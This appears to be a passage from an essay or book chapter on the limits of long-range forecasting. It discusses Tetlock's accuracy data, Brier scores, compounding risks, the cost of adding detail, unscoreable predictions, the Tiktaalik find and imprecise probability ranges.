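It is tempting to take the decline in accuracy over 25 years and extend it. Tetlock and colleagues fitted straight lines to their scores. For forecasters who were not experts, with t as the number of years ahead, the lines are

- nuclear weapons: error = 0.03 + 0.002t
- borders: error = 0.03 + 0.005t.

The first line reaches 0.25, the score for always saying 50 per cent, after 110 years (0.22/0.002). The second reaches it after 44 years. If these lines applied to forecasts of minds, a forecast even a thousand years ahead would be worthless.

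But we can't extend the lines that far. They are based on only three horizons, and the horizon and expertise together explain about 5 per cent of the variation in the scores. Raising or lowering the slope of the nuclear line by its published standard error moves the point where it reaches 0.25 to as early as 73 years or as late as 220. The researchers also fitted a curve to the same data, and on it border forecasts become as bad as coin-flipping just after 50 years, while nuclear forecasts are still better than coin-flipping after 100. The straight lines eventually give impossible scores, too. The one for borders passes 1, the worst possible Brier score, after 194 years.

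More fundamentally, error doesn't have to keep rising. In the study, 9 of 40 borders changed in 25 years. Suppose borders kept changing at that rate, and a forecaster knew only the rate.

| Years ahead | Share of borders that have changed at least once | Forecaster's expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 23% | 0.17 |
| 68 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 200 | 87% | 0.11 |
| 500 | 99.4% | 0.006 |

Forecasting whether a border will have moved is hardest over a period in which about half of all borders move. After 500 years almost all of them have moved, so it is very safe to predict that a given border will have moved. The forecaster would still have no idea where the new border ran, or whether either country still existed.

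Small chances of a rare disaster add up over many years, just as small chances added up over Sagan's many routes to intelligence. A 1 per cent chance each year becomes 63 per cent over a century. People in Tetlock's study tended to raise their estimates too little for longer periods, a mistake that would be enormous over a billion years. If an asteroid as large as the one that ended the dinosaurs arrives once every 100 million years on average, and nobody learns to deflect them, the chance of a billion years without one is about 0.005 per cent. A forecaster can therefore be almost certain of at least one such impact without knowing which animals will survive it.

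How far ahead we forecast matters less than what we are trying to predict. Astronomers can say roughly what the Sun will do in 5 billion years, although meteorologists can't say whether it will rain on a particular day next month. A forecast that any animals in a lighted ocean will include some with eyes depends on physics that should be the same in a billion years, so it doesn't obviously become less reliable with time. A forecast that the cleverest animals will by then be descended from crows depends on every extinction in between. We can't use the political record to judge the accuracy of forecasts like the one about eyes, because Tetlock's questions were all about what particular countries would do.

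### The cost of detail

Adding details lowers the probability of a forecast at any horizon. Suppose a forecaster describes an intelligent creature with ten features, and each has an 80 per cent chance of being right. If the features are independent, the chance that all ten are right is

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107,

or about 11 per cent. For the whole description to have an even chance, each feature would need a probability of about 93 per cent. Few of the claims about body and organisation in earlier sections deserve that much confidence.

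The features may not be independent. If all ten followed from a single cause, they would be right or wrong together, and the whole description could be as likely as any one feature, at 80 per cent. If some features made others less likely, as heavy brains and flight do, the whole could be much less likely than 11 per cent. A forecaster who wants to claim more than 11 per cent therefore has to explain why the features would occur together. Russell and Séguin tried to do this by arguing that a heavy head needs an upright neck and that an upright body can lose its tail, but their argument supports a higher figure only if each of these claims is true.

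The forecaster should also expect about eight of the ten features to be right, so the description may be mostly accurate even though it almost certainly contains an error. Giving each feature its own probability is better than offering one complete description, because anyone who later finds the creature, or one like it, can then score the features separately and learn which parts of the reasoning worked.

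### Forecasts that nobody can score

A forecast about a mind three billion years from now may never be checked. Nobody alive today will see the result, and whoever does see it is unlikely to have a copy of the forecast. Forecasters therefore lack the usual incentive to be accurate and the feedback that might help them improve.

Accuracy on nearer questions helps only a little in choosing between long-range forecasts. Tetlock's forecasters also gave probabilities for a nuclear war within 50 and 100 years, which nobody can fully score until 2097. The nuclear experts were more accurate than the others over the first 25 years, but favouring their longer forecasts makes little difference because the two groups gave nearly the same answers. The experts' average was 29 per cent at 50 years and 40 per cent at 100, compared with 30 and 42 for the others. Even if the answers had differed, someone who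 judges the next decade well may do so through knowledge of current governments and weapons programmes, which will be out of date by 2097.

Sometimes a forecaster can test the reasoning behind a forecast instead of the forecast itself. A theory about distant minds usually implies something about cases that people can examine now, such as gases on other planets, bacteria in flasks or networks trained without human text. It may also imply something about the past that nobody has checked yet. Neil Shubin and colleagues wanted a fossil from the period when fish were evolving into land animals. They searched river deposits in Arctic Canada because the rock was the right type and age, about 375 million years old, and in 2004 they found *Tiktaalik*, a fish with a neck and sturdy, limb-like fins. Their prediction covered a far longer span of time than any political forecast, but they could check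 it within a few years.

But a success like this doesn't confirm every step in the reasoning. In 2010 researchers in Poland described what appear to be footprints of four-legged animals from about 390 million years ago. If the researchers are right, such animals already existed when *Tiktaalik* lived, and Shubin's team was wrong about when the transition began. The team found the fossil anyway because similar fish had survived for millions of years. In the same way, someone could correctly predict which gases astronomers will find on old planets and still be wrong about how often those planets produce minds.

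If a claim has no consequences that anyone could ever check, we can still examine its logic and compare it with rival claims, but we can't find out whether the person who made it is good at making such claims.

### Ranges instead of single numbers

A forecaster who has to guess may also feel that giving a single probability would overstate how much they know. Someone might give a 50 per cent chance both to a fair coin landing heads and to the most intelligent creatures on a distant planet living in colonies, despite having long experience with coins and hardly any evidence about the creatures. Some philosophers and statisticians therefore allow imprecise probabilities, which are ranges such as 10 to 80 per cent. One can read that range as a guide to betting. The forecaster would pay up to 10 pence for a ticket worth £1 if the creatures live in colonies, would sell one for 80 pence or more,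 and wouldn't be committed to trading at any price in between.

Using ranges for probabilities shows how quickly uncertainty builds up. If each of the ten features in the earlier example has a probability between 70 and 90 per cent, the chance that all of them are right is between 0.7¹⁰ and 0.9¹⁰, or roughly 3 to 35 per cent. The single figure of 11 per cent left out most of this uncertainty. A range can also allow for unconceived alternatives, whose probability nobody can state exactly.

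The philosopher Adam Elga argued in 2010 that ranges can lead people to make foolish choices. Suppose someone offers our forecaster two bets, one after the other. The first loses £10 if the creatures live in colonies and wins £15 if they don't. The second wins £15 if they do and loses £10 if they don't. Anyone who takes both is certain to gain £5. But with a range of 10 to 80 per cent, each bet looks good at one end of the range and bad at the other, so the forecaster may refuse both. Someone with a single probability would always accept at least one. Defenders of ranges reply that a forecaster who knows both bets are coming can consider them together. That seems right, though people often don't know what choice they will face next.

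Ranges are also harder to score than single numbers. A forecaster who answers "between 0 and 100 per cent" to every question is never wrong but gives no information, so a scoring rule has to reward narrow ranges without encouraging false confidence. The Brier score discourages false confidence in single-number forecasts, because forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they really believe. Statisticians have no equally simple and accepted rule for ranges. Forecasters who want to be held to account might therefore give both, for example 40 per cent for colonies, with a range of 10 to 80. Other people could then score the single number if the answer became known, and use the range to judge how easily a new argument might change the forecast.
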